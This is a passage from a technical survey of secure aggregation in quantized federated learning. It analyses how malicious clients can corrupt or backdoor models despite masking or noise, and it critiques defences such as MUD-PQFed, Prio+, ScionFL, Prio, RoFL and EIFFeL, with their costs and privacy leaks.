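With a modulus of 65,536 and a check on every sum, the attacker again has to predict the honest clients' entries and keep its own entries within the range they leave.

Designers have reason to keep the modulus small, because a larger one requires more bits for each masked entry. Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation*, calculate that with 1,024 users and one-bit updates, just making the modulus large enough to hold the sum multiplies the traffic by 11. They instead fix the modulus, at 256 in their experiments, and let a small share of honest sums wrap round. The server estimates how often this happens from the distribution of the results and adjusts the rounding.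 Trying too hard to prevent wrapping made the rounding so coarse that accuracy fell. In such a system, honest clients' updates can produce any sum below the modulus, so the server can't detect an attack by looking for impossible sums.

*Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) instead has each client divide its values by the number of clients before rounding, so that the sum just fits the available range. With 25 clients, each honest client uses only a twenty-fifth of the range. A malicious client that uses the whole range has the influence of 25 clients, and the sum stays within the range as long as the honest clients' values roughly cancel out.

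Some protocols cannot use the smallest modulus. The protocol in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) needs a prime modulus, so 25 ternary clients would use 53 rather than 51, which leaves two impossible values, −26 and 26. A modulus that is too small for the precision of the updates can ruin a model even when every client is honest. In *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025), ten honest clients with a modulus of 32,767 reached 6.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 94.3% without secure aggregation.

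### When the server cannot read the sum

Ma and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption more vulnerable than masking because the server cannot read even the sum. This is true of some designs. In *BatchCrypt*, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) built for organizations such as banks and hospitals, the clients share one pair of keys, so only they can decrypt the sum. This deliberately keeps the finished model from the server, which may belong to a cloud company that has no right to it, but it also prevents the server from checking whether a sum is possible.

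The clients could check the sum instead, but they would face the same limits as a server that checks a masked sum. In other designs, the server does obtain the sum. Ma and colleagues also describe an encryption scheme in which the server combines partial decryptions from all the clients. Whether anyone can check the sum therefore depends on who can decrypt it, not on homomorphic encryption itself.

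BatchCrypt saves time by packing many rounded values into one long integer before encrypting it. It leaves padding between the values and gives each one two sign bits, so that sums of honest clients' values do not run into the neighbouring values and the clients can detect an overflow.

### Privacy noise as cover

Many systems protect clients with random noise, instead of encryption or in addition to it. Under local differential privacy, each client randomizes its update before sending it, so that the randomized update depends only slightly on any single training example. A parameter $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values mean more noise.

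In LDP-FL, clients add this noise by choosing randomly between the two allowed values. With $\epsilon$ at 0.75, which Wang and colleagues used for MNIST, an honest client whose weight is at the top of its range sends the upper value only 68% of the time. So although the server can read the entry, a lower value is weak evidence that anything is wrong. The server also can't detect the attack from the vector's length, which often reveals an oversized update, because every entry can take only two values. In two other systems that add noise during training, attacks at the same $\epsilon$ were highly effective with only 5–10% of clients malicious, even when the server used aggregation rules designed to limit the influence of outliers.

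Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, tested how noise affects the detection of backdoors. They confirmed earlier findings that noise makes backdoors less effective, but also found that it makes malicious updates look like honest ones. In one test on MNIST with 30 clients per round, six of them malicious, a defence called DeepSight kept only 4% of the malicious updates when the attackers skipped the noise, and the backdoor worked about 11% of the time. When the attackers added noise like everyone else, DeepSight kept all of their updates, and the backdoor worked about 96% of the time. Two of the six defences tested kept nearly all the malicious updates even when the attackers skipped the noise. When attackers coordinated their noise, the backdoor worked 90.3% of the time on average across the six defences.

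These results concern backdoor attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to keep working, so they do not show how well noise would hide an attempt to ruin it. Noise also hides updates differently from encryption. The server cannot read a masked update, so it cannot detect even an entry of a million, while the sum remains exact. With noise alone, the server can still read each update and reject an entry of 25 in a system that allows only two values. The noise hides malicious updates that already resemble honest ones, and some of the noise remains in the sum.

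The sum check becomes less reliable when clients add random noise to their updates before masking them. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes a method that uses whole-number noise, and lists wrapping at the modulus as a source of error. This noise has no upper limit, so an honest client can occasionally send a large value. A server that checks the sums would need a threshold for how unlikely a sum must be before it rejects the round, and would sometimes reject rounds in which every client was honest.

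## Can overlapping groups identify the malicious client?

If the sum over 100 clients is impossible, any of the 100 could be responsible. If the server also had sums over smaller groups, and no two clients belonged to the same combination of groups, it could use the impossible sums to identify a single client. Dekker and Erkin built a protocol on this idea for private measurements such as electricity readings, and Ma and colleagues adapted it to quantized federated learning under the name MUD-PQFed. The protocol identifies a lone attacker who sends large out-of-range values. With two or more attackers, it often flags honest clients as well. One of its checks also lets the server read every ternary update.

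### Sixteen clients on a grid

The server numbers 16 clients from 0 to 15 and places them on a 4 by 4 grid, row by row. Each row and each column is a group, which makes eight groups of four. Client 5, for example, is the only client in both the row with clients 4, 6 and 7 and the column with clients 1, 9 and 13.

Each client sends its update twice, with one mask for its row and another for its column. To create the masks, every pair of clients in a group exchanges two random numbers, one in each direction. The numbers pass through the server in encrypted form. Client $i$ then computes its mask for group $j$ by adding the numbers it sent to the others in the group and subtracting those it received:

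$$s_{i,j} = \sum_{k \in \text{group } j,\; k \neq i} \left(r_{i \to k} - r_{k \to i}\right)$$

As in ordinary secure aggregation, the masks in each group add up to zero. A client needs to agree on masks only with the six others in its row and column, not all 15 others. Clients need to exchange seeds only once, at registration.

Suppose the clients in the top row hold 1, −1, 0 and 1 for some entry, and their masks are 7, −3, 5 and −9. They send 8, −4, 5 and −8, which add up to 1, the correct sum. Client 0 has a different mask for its column, say 12, and sends 13.

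### Three checks on every group

With masks alone, client 0 could send one entry to its row and a different one to its column. To prevent this, each client also sends a commitment $g^s$ to each mask $s$. Here $g$ is a public element of an algebraic structure, such as an elliptic curve, in which powers are easy to compute. Recovering the exponent is infeasible if it could be any of a huge number of values. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so the server can calculate with masks it does not know.

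In the mask check, the server multiplies a group's commitments. For the top row, $g^{7} \cdot g^{-3} \cdot g^{5} \cdot g^{-9} = g^0 = 1$. If the product is not 1, someone in the group used a wrong mask, and the server flags the group.

In the consistency check, the server takes the masked entry $m = w + s$, where $w$ is the client's real entry, and removes the mask in the exponent:

$$g^{m} \cdot \left(g^{s}\right)^{-1} = g^{w + s - s} = g^{w}$$

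For client 0, $g^8 / g^7$ and $g^{13} / g^{12}$ both give $g^1$. If the two results differ, the client sent different entries to its two groups, and the server flags both.

In the range check, the server adds the masked entries of a group and flags the group if the sum is outside the range that honest clients can produce, which is −4 to 4 for four ternary clients. If client 0 adds 50 to its entry, it sends 58 and 63. It passes the mask check and the consistency check, but the top row now sums to 51, and the left column's sum is also far above 4. The server flags both groups, and only client 0 belongs to both.

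The server then leaves the flagged groups out of the average. Of the 32 copies it received, it discards eight, two from the attacker and six from honest clients. These six honest clients still contribute through their other group, at half their usual weight. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with one or two attackers, the model was about as accurate with this protocol as without an attack. The clients in those experiments had evenly mixed data, so losing some honest copies could not reduce accuracy much. It could reduce accuracy more if one hospital held most of the examples of a rare disease.

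### Two attackers incriminate two honest clients

Suppose clients 0 and 5 both send out-of-range values. The server flags two rows and two columns, and these cross at four clients.

| | Column 1, flagged | Column 2, flagged | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1, flagged** | 0, attacker | 1, honest but accused | 2 | 3 |
| **Row 2, flagged** | 4, honest but accused | 5, attacker | 6 | 7 |
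| **Row 3** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **Row 4** | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

The server cannot tell from the flags which pair attacked, because an attack by clients 1 and 4 would have flagged the same four groups. It therefore labels all four clients where the flagged rows and columns cross as malicious. If the attackers share a row, as clients 0 and 1 do, the server flags that row and two columns, which cross it only at the attackers.

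If $a$ attackers occupy $R$ rows and $C$ columns, and the server flags all their groups, it accuses $R \times C$ clients, of whom $R \times C - a$ are honest. The false positive rates that Ma and colleagues measured for two attackers in different rows and columns match this formula, apart from rounding. The last column below comes from counting positions on the grid. With $d$ clients per group, two randomly placed attackers share no group with probability $(d-1)/(d+1)$.

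| Clients | Honest clients accused | False positive rate | Chance that two attackers share no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 of 7 | 28.60% | 50% |
| 16 | 2 of 14 | 14.29% | 60% |
| 25 | 2 of 23 | 8.69% | 67% |
| 64 | 2 of 62 | 3.23% | 78% |

The false positive rate falls only because the number of honest clients increases. The number of wrongly accused clients stays at two, and the unlucky placement becomes more common as the grid grows. This is a serious problem because Ma and colleagues want to use the protocol to penalize clients, and half of the penalties would then fall on innocent ones.

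When the attackers are clients 0 and 5, the two innocent clients, 1 and 4, also lose their influence on the model. Ma and colleagues note that 16 copies remain, as many as in a plain average of 16 clients. But these copies come from only 12 clients, four of which count twice.

Malicious clients are harder to identify when there are more of them, and Ma and colleagues tested no more than two on a flat grid. If five attackers are on the diagonal of a 5 by 5 grid, each is in a different row and column, so the server flags all ten groups. It then labels all 25 clients malicious, although 20 are honest, and has no updates left to average. In general, $\sqrt{n}$ attackers are enough to do this to $n$ clients, which is 8 of 64 or 10 of 100.

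Five attackers placed at random have about a 0.2% chance of landing in five different rows and five different columns. On average, however, random placement still leads the server to accuse 12 or 13 of the 25 clients, more than half of whom are honest.

### What a third dimension changes

The server can also arrange 64 clients in a 4 by 4 by 4 cube. Each client belongs to three groups of four, which are the three straight lines through its position. The server accuses a client only if it has flagged all three groups. Two clients share at most one line, so it takes three attackers, one on each line, to get an honest client accused. Dekker and Erkin prove more generally that if every client belongs to $\ell$ groups, fewer than $\ell$ attackers can never cause a false accusation.

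Ma and colleagues extend the guarantee to exactly $\ell$ attackers if at least two of them share a group. In their tests with cubes, the server accused honest clients in only one setting, which had eight clients, including three attackers who shared no group. It accused one of the five honest clients (20%). With 27 and 64 clients, three attackers who shared no group caused no false accusations.

Those two zeros depend on the attackers' positions. Attackers at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) share no group, but together they cause all three lines through (0,0,0) to be flagged, which incriminates the honest client there, however large the cube is. Counting all such placements shows that three randomly placed attackers would incriminate an honest client about 7% of the time with 27 clients and 4% of the time with 64.

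A cube also makes it harder for attackers to ruin a whole round. It takes at least 16 attackers to get all 48 groups of a 4 by 4 by 4 cube flagged, while eight can get all 16 groups of an 8 by 8 grid flagged. However, each client in a cube has to send three copies of its update, and the server must flag three groups before it can identify an attacker.

Both arrangements work only with certain numbers of clients, such as 16, 25, 27 or 64. The master's thesis in which Dekker and Erkin's protocol began includes extensions for incomplete grids and for clients who join or leave. Clients who stop responding during training are a bigger problem, because the masks in their groups no longer cancel. If each client fails to respond 10% of the time, about a third of groups of four are incomplete in any round. This weakness is tolerable for a fixed set of hospitals with reliable connections, but much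 less so for phones.

### Attackers who are not caught

Ma and colleagues report a true positive rate of 100% in every row of their main detection tables, and state in their first theorem that the protocol always achieves this rate. However, their proof covers only false accusations. It does not show that the server flags every group containing an attacker, and the server may miss a group if the attacker's changes are small.

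Whether the server flags a group depends on the limits in the range check. Dekker and Erkin use the lowest and highest sums that honest clients can produce, which are $-d$ and $d$ for a group of $d$ ternary clients. Ma and colleagues specify only that the sum must lie in a "reasonable range" in their preprint.

With Dekker and Erkin's limits, let $H$ be the sum a group would have had without the attack. A positive addition $v$ stays hidden if

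$$H + v \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le d - H \le 2d$$

In a group of four, adding 4 to an entry stays hidden if $H$ is zero or less. Adding 8 stays hidden only if all four clients would have sent −1, and adding 9 never does. The change has to stay hidden in every entry the attacker alters. If the three values were equally likely and the clients independent, adding 2 would stay hidden in a single entry 94% of the time, but almost never in 600 entries at once. The attacker therefore again has to predict which entries have a low enough $H$.

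The groups greatly reduce what such an attacker can achieve. The server discards flagged groups, so a malicious value reaches the model only through groups whose sums still look possible. The attacker can move each of these sums by at most $2d$. On a flat grid with $n = d^2$ clients, the server averages $2n$ copies, so a single attacker who stays hidden in both of its groups moves the mean by at most

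$$\frac{2 \cdot 2d}{2n} = \frac{2d}{n} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 clients on a grid, a hidden attacker can move the mean by at most 0.2. A client that sends only allowed values can move it by 0.02, so the attacker has at most the influence of ten clients, the size of one group. If the server checked only the sum over all 100 clients, the attacker could move the mean by up to 2. In a cube, the limit is also $2d/n$, where $d$ is the group size and $n$ is the number of clients, but the groups are smaller. For 64 clients, the limit is 0.25 on a grid and 0.125 in a cube.

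Ma and colleagues' figures show missed detections. In a test with four clients, one of them malicious, the true positive rate fell when the attacker altered few parameters or changed them only slightly. When the attacker altered only 140 parameters, the server caught the larger additions, of up to 9, within about ten rounds but missed additions of 6 for the first 20 rounds. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker who escapes notice has also failed to ruin the model, because accuracy barely changed.

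The limit of $2d/n$ partly supports this reply, but the missed detections are hard to reconcile with exact limits. On a 2 by 2 grid, $d$ is 2, so an addition of 6 is always out of bounds and the server should flag both of the attacker's groups at once. Even on a 5 by 5 grid, an addition of 6 stays hidden only if the group's sum would have been negative in all 140 entries. Unless the test used much larger groups, the server must have applied looser limits, which allow a hidden attacker to do more damage than $2d/n$. The attacker in this test also did not choose its entries to suit the other clients' values.

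Dekker and Erkin's method may take several rounds to identify an attacker. The server keeps a record of flagged groups across rounds and identifies a client once it has flagged each of that client's groups at least once. For a client in two groups, this takes 2.7 rounds on average if the attack has a 50% chance of exposing each group in any round, and nearly 15 if the chance is 10%.

Attackers who work together can avoid accusation even with large values. Suppose clients 0 and 1 share a row, and client 0 adds 50 while client 1 subtracts 50. The sum of their row does not change, so the server flags only their two columns and accuses nobody. This does not corrupt the model, because the server discards both columns and the two changes cancel in the row, but the pair can make the server discard two columns in every round. Dekker and Erkin point out that attackers can avoid detection completely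 only if the sum of their values is valid.

Two attackers can also get an honest client accused in their place. Client 0 uses a wrong mask for its row and commits to that same wrong mask. It passes the consistency check because removing the mask still leaves the same entry, and only its row fails the mask check. Client 5 does the same in its column. The server then flags row 1 and column 2 and accuses client 1, the honest client where they cross.

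This attack follows from the rules for flagging groups, but neither Dekker and Erkin nor Ma and colleagues test it. It contradicts the claim that the true positive rate is always 100%, but not Dekker and Erkin's theorem, which on a flat grid covers only a single attacker.

### The consistency check reveals the update

The consistency check gives the server $g^w$ for every entry of every client. Recovering $w$ would be infeasible if it could be any of $2^{256}$ numbers, but a ternary entry has only three possible values. The server can compute all three results in advance:

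| What the server computes | The client's entry |
|---|---|
| $g^{-1}$ | −1 |
| $1$ | 0 |
| $g$ | 1 |

The server can read the whole update by looking up each result in this table. It can do this without deviating from the protocol, because it computes these values anyway. The masks therefore no longer protect the clients' training data from an honest-but-curious server.

Ma and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, which follows from the formula for their second check. In the abstract of their journal version, they assume that encryption prevents anyone from auditing the parameters, but with $g^w$ the server could audit each one. An entry of 51 would produce a result that is not in the table, so the server could identify every client that sends an out-of-range value, without using groups or accusing honest clients. If the commitments take this form, a ternary system therefore does not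 need the grid, and the privacy the grid was meant to preserve is already lost.

Dekker and Erkin's original protocol has the same problem whenever the range of honest values is small enough to search. In their example, values range from 5 to 15, so a table with 11 rows is enough. In their privacy analysis, they show that the masks hide the values and that the group sums leave some values undetermined, but they do not consider what the server can learn from $g^w$.

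Dekker's doctoral dissertation, *Graph-Based Reconstruction in Summation Sequences* (2025), reprints the protocol and its privacy analysis without a warning about small ranges. A later chapter, written with Palazzo and others, does criticize a protocol by Ren and colleagues for this kind of weakness, because an attacker can find the committed values by trying all possibilities when there are few of them. The chapter also explains that its own protocol deliberately prevents anyone from verifying an individual user's signature, because that would expose the user's value to the same kind of search.

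The same chapter describes Pedersen commitments, which could repair the consistency check. A Pedersen commitment, $g^w h^t$, includes a second random exponent $t$, which makes a table of possible entries useless. The client would then have to prove that its two commitments contain the same $w$ without revealing it. Such proofs exist, but they are zero-knowledge proofs, which Dekker and Erkin designed their protocol to avoid because of the burden they place on users.

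### Small groups leak through their sums

Even with a repaired consistency check, the server would still learn the sum of each group, and a sum over four clients reveals more about each of them than a sum over 16. If a group's sum for an entry is 4, all four clients sent 1. If the values −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely and the clients are independent, a group's sum is 4 or −4 in about 2.5% of entries. In the MNIST network with 24,330 parameters, this would reveal about 600 entries of each client's update. The server could read more entries if the clients agreed more often.

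The leak is worst on the smallest grid. Four ternary entries on a 2 by 2 grid can form 81 combinations, and 50 of these have row and column sums that no other combination shares. If all values are equally likely, the server could work out all four clients' entries from the sums alone 62% of the time. Ma and colleagues used four clients to measure traffic and study missed detections.

Dekker and Erkin prove that the eight sums of a 4 by 4 grid leave nine of the 16 values undetermined. The proof treats these values as ordinary numbers without limits, so it does not rule out the leaks above. Dekker's dissertation lists partial leakage as a limitation, giving the example that if three non-negative numbers add up to 100, none can exceed 100.

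Small groups also make it easier for curious clients to collude with the server. Three clients in a row of four can expose the fourth client's update by telling the server what they sent. Under ordinary secure aggregation with 16 clients, the other 15 would all have to cooperate. Dekker and Erkin exclude such cases by assuming that every group with an honest client contains at least one other honest client who does not collude with the server. They point out that a 2 by 2 grid cannot withstand even one colluding client.

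### What the commitments cost

In Ma and colleagues' measurements with four clients, one round of ternary training takes 15.6 KB without the protocol and 62.608 KB with it. For binary training, which used a larger network, the figures are 26 KB and 104.208 KB. They attribute the fourfold increase to each client belonging to two groups, each of which receives a masked update and a set of commitments. Both totals are exactly 208 bytes more than four times the figure without the protocol.

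These figures leave too little room for the commitments. Divided over 24,330 parameters, 15.6 KB is about 5 bits each, so the total allows about 5 bits for each masked entry and another 5 bits for its commitment. A commitment of 5 bits can take only 32 values, and anyone could find the exponent by trying them all. Dekker and Erkin assume 256-bit elliptic curves, on which a commitment takes 33 bytes. Counting only 32 bytes each, one commitment per parameter would take about 779 KB per copy:

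| | Size for 24,330 parameters |
|---|---|
| Ternary update without protection, as measured | 15.6 KB |
| Update at full 32-bit precision | 97 KB |
| MUD-PQFed with two copies, as measured | 62.6 KB |
| 256-bit commitments for one copy | 779 KB |
| 256-bit commitments for two copies | 1,557 KB |

The commitments alone would then be 16 times as large as the full-precision update that quantization was meant to shrink, and would increase the ternary system's traffic about a hundredfold. Ma and colleagues rejected homomorphic encryption partly because it can increase traffic by hundreds of times, so their protocol would lose much of its advantage.

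Five bits are also too few for the masked entries. The mask check requires the masks to add up to exactly zero in the exponent, so the masks cannot wrap round at a small modulus such as 32. Without wrapping, small masks sometimes reveal the entry. If masks run from −14 to 14 and a client sends 15, its entry must be 1. Larger masks make this rare but need more bits.

The overhead is easy to overlook because the original protocol sends little data in its intended use, where an electricity meter reports one number per round. Dekker and Erkin assume 4 bytes for the masked reading and 33 for the commitment, so a meter sends 74 bytes in total to its two groups. With a neural network, a client must send this much for every parameter, which comes to 1.8 MB for the small MNIST network.

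A client could instead make one commitment to all the masks of a copy, by raising a different public element to each mask and multiplying the results:

$$D = g_1^{s_1} \cdot g_2^{s_2} \cdots g_p^{s_p}$$

This takes 33 bytes regardless of the number of parameters $p$, and the mask check and the consistency check still work. The server would obtain a single value for the whole update, and a table of all possible ternary updates would need $3^{24{,}330}$ rows. The server could still confirm a correct guess of the complete update, and guessing becomes easier late in training, when few weights change. The group sums would leak as before, and two attackers in different rows and columns would still make two honest clients look malicious.

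## Can clients be prevented from sending out-of-range values at all?

MUD-PQFed uses overlapping groups to look for illegal values after clients have sent them. Two other approaches keep such values out of the sum. In one, each client splits its entries between several servers, using an encoding that can only produce allowed values when decoded. In the other, each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden entries are legal. Both approaches work, but the encoding requires servers that do not collude, and most proofs make an update much larger than it was before quantization.

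### An encoding with no room for 25

Suppose two servers, A and B, collect one-bit updates. A client sends each server one bit, chosen so that the exclusive-or of the two bits equals its entry. Exclusive-or is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal. To send a 1, the client picks a random bit for A, say 0, and then sends B the opposite bit, 1. Whatever the entry, each server is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1, so the servers can recover the entry only by combining their bits.

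A malicious client can choose both bits freely, but the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 decode to 0, 1, 1 and 0, so no choice produces an out-of-range value such as 25. If the client sends a longer message, the server that receives it can reject it for its length. The servers therefore never have to search the sums for an out-of-range value or work out which client sent it.

*Prio+* (Jaffe, 2023) applies this idea to private statistics. If every share has $L$ bits, so does their exclusive-or, and the decoded value must lie between 0 and $2^L - 1$. The check requires almost no work from the client. When tens of thousands of clients answered a true/false question, they encoded their answers over 350 times faster than with the original Prio system's proofs, and their messages were nearly five times smaller.

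Encoding a ternary entry directly in two bits would leave one of the four bit patterns without a valid meaning. A client could instead send each entry as the difference of two shared bits. Then 1 − 0 gives 1, 0 − 1 gives −1, and both 0 − 0 and 1 − 1 give 0, so every message is again legal.

A single server cannot use this encoding with masks that cancel. If the masks cancelled under exclusive-or, the server would learn only whether the number of 1s was odd or even. For the server to get a count, the masks must cancel under ordinary addition, which requires a larger modulus and so allows clients to send out-of-range values.

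### Turning shared bits into a sum

With two servers, the count still takes some work, because the servers cannot simply add up their shares. Suppose three clients send 1, 1 and 0:

| | Share at A | Share at B | Client's bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Client 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Client 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The servers' totals add up to 4 instead of 2, because client 3's two 1s count as 2 when they should cancel. For a bit $b$ with shares $b_1$ and $b_2$, the correct conversion is

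$$b = b_1 + b_2 - 2\,b_1 b_2$$

The product is 1 only for client 3, so the corrected total is 4 − 2 = 2. But A holds only $b_1$ and B holds only $b_2$, so neither can compute the product alone.

Prio+ gets around this with random bits that the servers prepare in advance. The servers hold each random bit $r$ both as exclusive-or shares and as additive shares, which sum to $r$, but neither server knows $r$ itself. To convert a client's bit $b$, they compute the exclusive-or of $b$ and $r$ and reveal it to each other, which tells them nothing about $b$ because $r$ is random. If the result is 0, $b$ equals $r$, and if it is 1, $b$ equals $1 - r$. Either way, the servers can turn their additive shares of $r$ into additive shares of $b$ without further messages, and then add these up over all clients.

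### What ScionFL's servers pay

ScionFL applies this encoding to federated learning with one-bit updates. Each client agrees on a random seed with each server in advance. The client expands each seed into random bits, combines them by exclusive-or into a mask, and sends its masked bits to one server. It uploads one bit per entry, the same as without protection, so the overhead falls on the servers.

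Ben-Itzhak and colleagues calculated the traffic between three servers that train LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST with 500 clients per round. Converting every bit exactly and multiplying it by its client's scale factor requires 16.14 GB per round. Averaging the bits and the scale factors separately reduces this to 1.54 GB, and converting the bits approximately as well reduces it to 0.94 GB. With both shortcuts, the model reached 98.71% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, against 99.04% with exact aggregation. The servers can exchange nearly all of this data before the round begins, since it does not depend on the updates.

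The results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable. With 40 clients per round, traffic fell from 101 GB to 8 GB, but accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than with exact aggregation. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues expect this gap to close with thousands of clients, because the errors would cancel better, but their hardware could not simulate that many. They also suggest switching to the exact method for the last rounds of training. They measured accuracy in a simulation of the protocol, but did not measure how long the servers would take.

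In a comparison without scale factors, the servers exchanged about 41 bytes for every bit a client sent, or 25 bytes with the approximate conversion. Prio+'s method, adapted to three servers, required 99 bytes. The encoding therefore preserves quantization's bandwidth savings on phones, but it does so by adding much more traffic between data centres.

The approximate conversion also weakens the guarantee that every message decodes to 0 or 1. With three shares, the exact formula is

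$$b = b_1 + b_2 + b_3 - 2\,(b_1 b_2 + b_1 b_3 + b_2 b_3) + 4\,b_1 b_2 b_3$$

ScionFL replaces the middle term, which is expensive to compute, with its average of −1.5:

$$\hat{b} = b_1 + b_2 + b_3 - 1.5 + 4\,b_1 b_2 b_3$$

The result is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 5.5, depending on the shares. It is correct on average if the shares are random, so honest clients' errors tend to cancel.

However, a malicious client knows its own masks and can choose each bit to exploit the approximation error. If the servers apply the approximation to the masks, as ScionFL does to reduce preparation, the client can make its entries average anything from −0.75 to 1.75 instead of 0 to 1. This gives it 2.5 times the influence of a client limited to allowed values, but far less than it would gain by sending 25. Exact conversion with separately averaged scale factors avoids the problem but adds 0.6 GB per round.

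ScionFL protects clients' privacy if at least one server is honest, but the result is correct only if every server follows the protocol, because a server that adds 50 to its share of a sum changes the sum by 50. The encoding also restricts only the bits, so a client can still inflate its scale factors.

### Proving that a hidden number is legal

A proof of legality can start from a simple equation. A bit satisfies $x(x - 1) = 0$, and a ternary entry satisfies

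$$x(x - 1)(x + 1) = 0$$

If $x$ is 25, the second product is 25 × 24 × 26 = 15,600. The modulus has to be prime, because otherwise a product can wrap round to zero even when none of its factors is zero. With the earlier example's modulus of 16, a client could send 7, since 7 × 6 × 8 = 336, which is 21 × 16.

The client has to show that the equation holds without revealing $x$. In Prio, it splits each entry into random-looking shares that add up to the entry modulo a large prime, one for each server. The servers can add hidden numbers and multiply them by known constants by working on their own shares, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires communication. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh therefore have the client do the multiplications and let the servers verify them all together:

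1. The client lists the $M$ multiplications in the check, such as $x$ times $x - 1$ for each bit. It constructs a polynomial $f$ that takes the value of the first factor of multiplication $t$ at the point $t$, and a polynomial $g$ that does the same for the second factors. Random values at the point 0 help to hide the entries.
2. It multiplies the polynomials to get $h = f \cdot g$, whose value at each point $t$ is the result of multiplication $t$. It sends each server a share of $h$.
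3. The servers construct their own shares of $f$ and $g$ from their shares of the entries and of $h$. This takes no messages between them.
4. They pick a random point $r$ and test whether $f(r)\,g(r) = h(r)$. For this one multiplication of hidden numbers they use random helper values from the client.
5. They check that the results in $h$ that should be zero are zero.

Suppose a client sends 25 where a bit belongs. The product is then 25 × 24 = 600. If the client puts 600 into $h$, the client fails the last step. If it puts in 0, $h$ is no longer the product of $f$ and $g$. The random test almost certainly detects this, because two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a few points. The test misses the difference with probability at most $(2M + 1)/p$, where $p$ is the prime. Incorrect helper values do not improve the client's odds, because it has to choose them before it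 knows $r$.

The ternary check takes two multiplications per entry, or 48,660 for the MNIST network with 24,330 parameters. With an 87-bit prime, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh used in most of their tests, an illegal update would pass less than once in $10^{21}$ attempts. The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes to check an update, however long it is.

The client's work grows with the length of the update. Preparing 1,000 four-bit numbers took 0.22 seconds on a workstation and 1.06 seconds on a Samsung Galaxy S III, a 2012 phone. Each four-bit number needs four multiplications, one to check each bit. If time is proportional to the number of multiplications, the ternary MNIST update would take about 3 seconds on the workstation and 13 on the phone.

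As in ScionFL, one honest server is enough for privacy, but the checks are reliable only if all the servers are honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh explain that if the system tolerated faulty servers, privacy would require more honest ones. A system with $s$ servers that produced correct results despite $k$ faulty ones could protect privacy against at most $s - k - 1$ colluding servers.

### Range proofs with a single server

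Many federated learning systems have only one server, so they cannot split entries this way. *RoFL* (2021) adds proofs to ordinary masked aggregation with one server. For an entry $w$ and mask $r$, the client sends the pair

$$\left(g^{w} h^{r},\; g^{r}\right)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. The first part is a Pedersen commitment, so the server cannot look up the entry in a table as it can with MUD-PQFed's $g^w$. When it multiplies the pairs from all clients and removes the combined mask, it obtains $g$ raised to the sum of the entries. The sum is small enough for the server to find by search.

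The client then proves that each $w$ lies in the allowed range. A range proof treats a number as a string of binary digits and shows that each digit is 0 or 1, so a number with eight binary digits cannot exceed 255. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, which combines the proofs for all entries into one proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. If a client's proof fails, the server discards the update and can identify the client that sent it.

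For 8,192 entries of 8 bits each, the client needed 5.5 seconds on a cloud server, and the aggregation server needed 0.57 seconds to verify the result. The combined range proof took about 1 KB, but the pairs took 524 KB. Proving that the client used the same $r$ in both parts of each pair took another 1,049 KB. In total, the client sent 192 bytes for each one-byte entry. A different proof system, Groth16, shrank the proof to 192 bytes, but the client then needed 610 seconds, and a trusted party had to generate the system's parameters.

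The server can save computation by checking a random sample of the entries. It picks the sample after the client has sent the pairs and can no longer change them. In the MNIST attack on 600 of 24,330 parameters, a check of 1% of the entries would miss the attacker only about 0.2% of the time. But an attacker who altered only ten entries would escape about 90% of the time in any one round. Sampling does little to reduce traffic, since the client still has to send a pair for every entry.

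RoFL can also limit the norm of the whole update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The client commits to each square and proves that the total is below a limit. RoFL still needs a range proof for each entry, because a large sum of squares could wrap round to a small one. With a modulus of 101, for example, the squares of 10 and 1 add up to 101, which wraps to 0.

A norm limit stopped the one-round backdoors in RoFL's tests. Without it, one of 30 clients planted a backdoor in a digit classifier by multiplying its update by 30, and one of 40 did the same to a CIFAR-10 classifier by multiplying its update by 100. All three adaptive attacks tested failed once the server enforced a suitable limit, but a loose limit let the attacks through and a tight one slowed training. RoFL sets the limit at 1.5 times the median of the norms that the clients report, which remains useful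 as long as most of them are honest.

For ternary updates, checking each entry is stricter than limiting the norm, because it rejects even a value of 2. An honest update for the MNIST network can have a norm of up to 156, the square root of 24,330. A server that allowed this norm would also accept an update with one entry of 156 and the rest zero, or one with 38 entries of 25 and the rest zero. If a malicious client spread its changes over the 600 weights of the earlier attack, it could set each to about 6, well below the 50 that ruined the model.

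### Clients that check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also uses a single server, but its clients do the work of Prio's other servers. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and distributes them among all the other clients. Any $m + 1$ shares are enough to reconstruct an update, while $m$ shares reveal nothing about it, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients the system is designed to tolerate. Every client computes a short summary of its share of each proof, and the server combines the summaries to decide which updates are legal.

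Malicious clients can submit false summaries to protect an accomplice or incriminate an honest client. The server can correct for this because it receives more summaries than it needs. EIFFeL guarantees the result if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. The server removes illegal updates and keeps the rest, so a client cannot stop the training by sending an illegal value every round.

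EIFFeL can enforce any condition that consists of additions and multiplications, on single entries or on the whole update. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, it trained an MNIST classifier to the same accuracy as without an attack and took 2.4 seconds per round. Traffic is a bigger problem than running time, because each client sends each of the other 99 a share as long as its whole update. The load on each client grows with the product of the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the length of the update.

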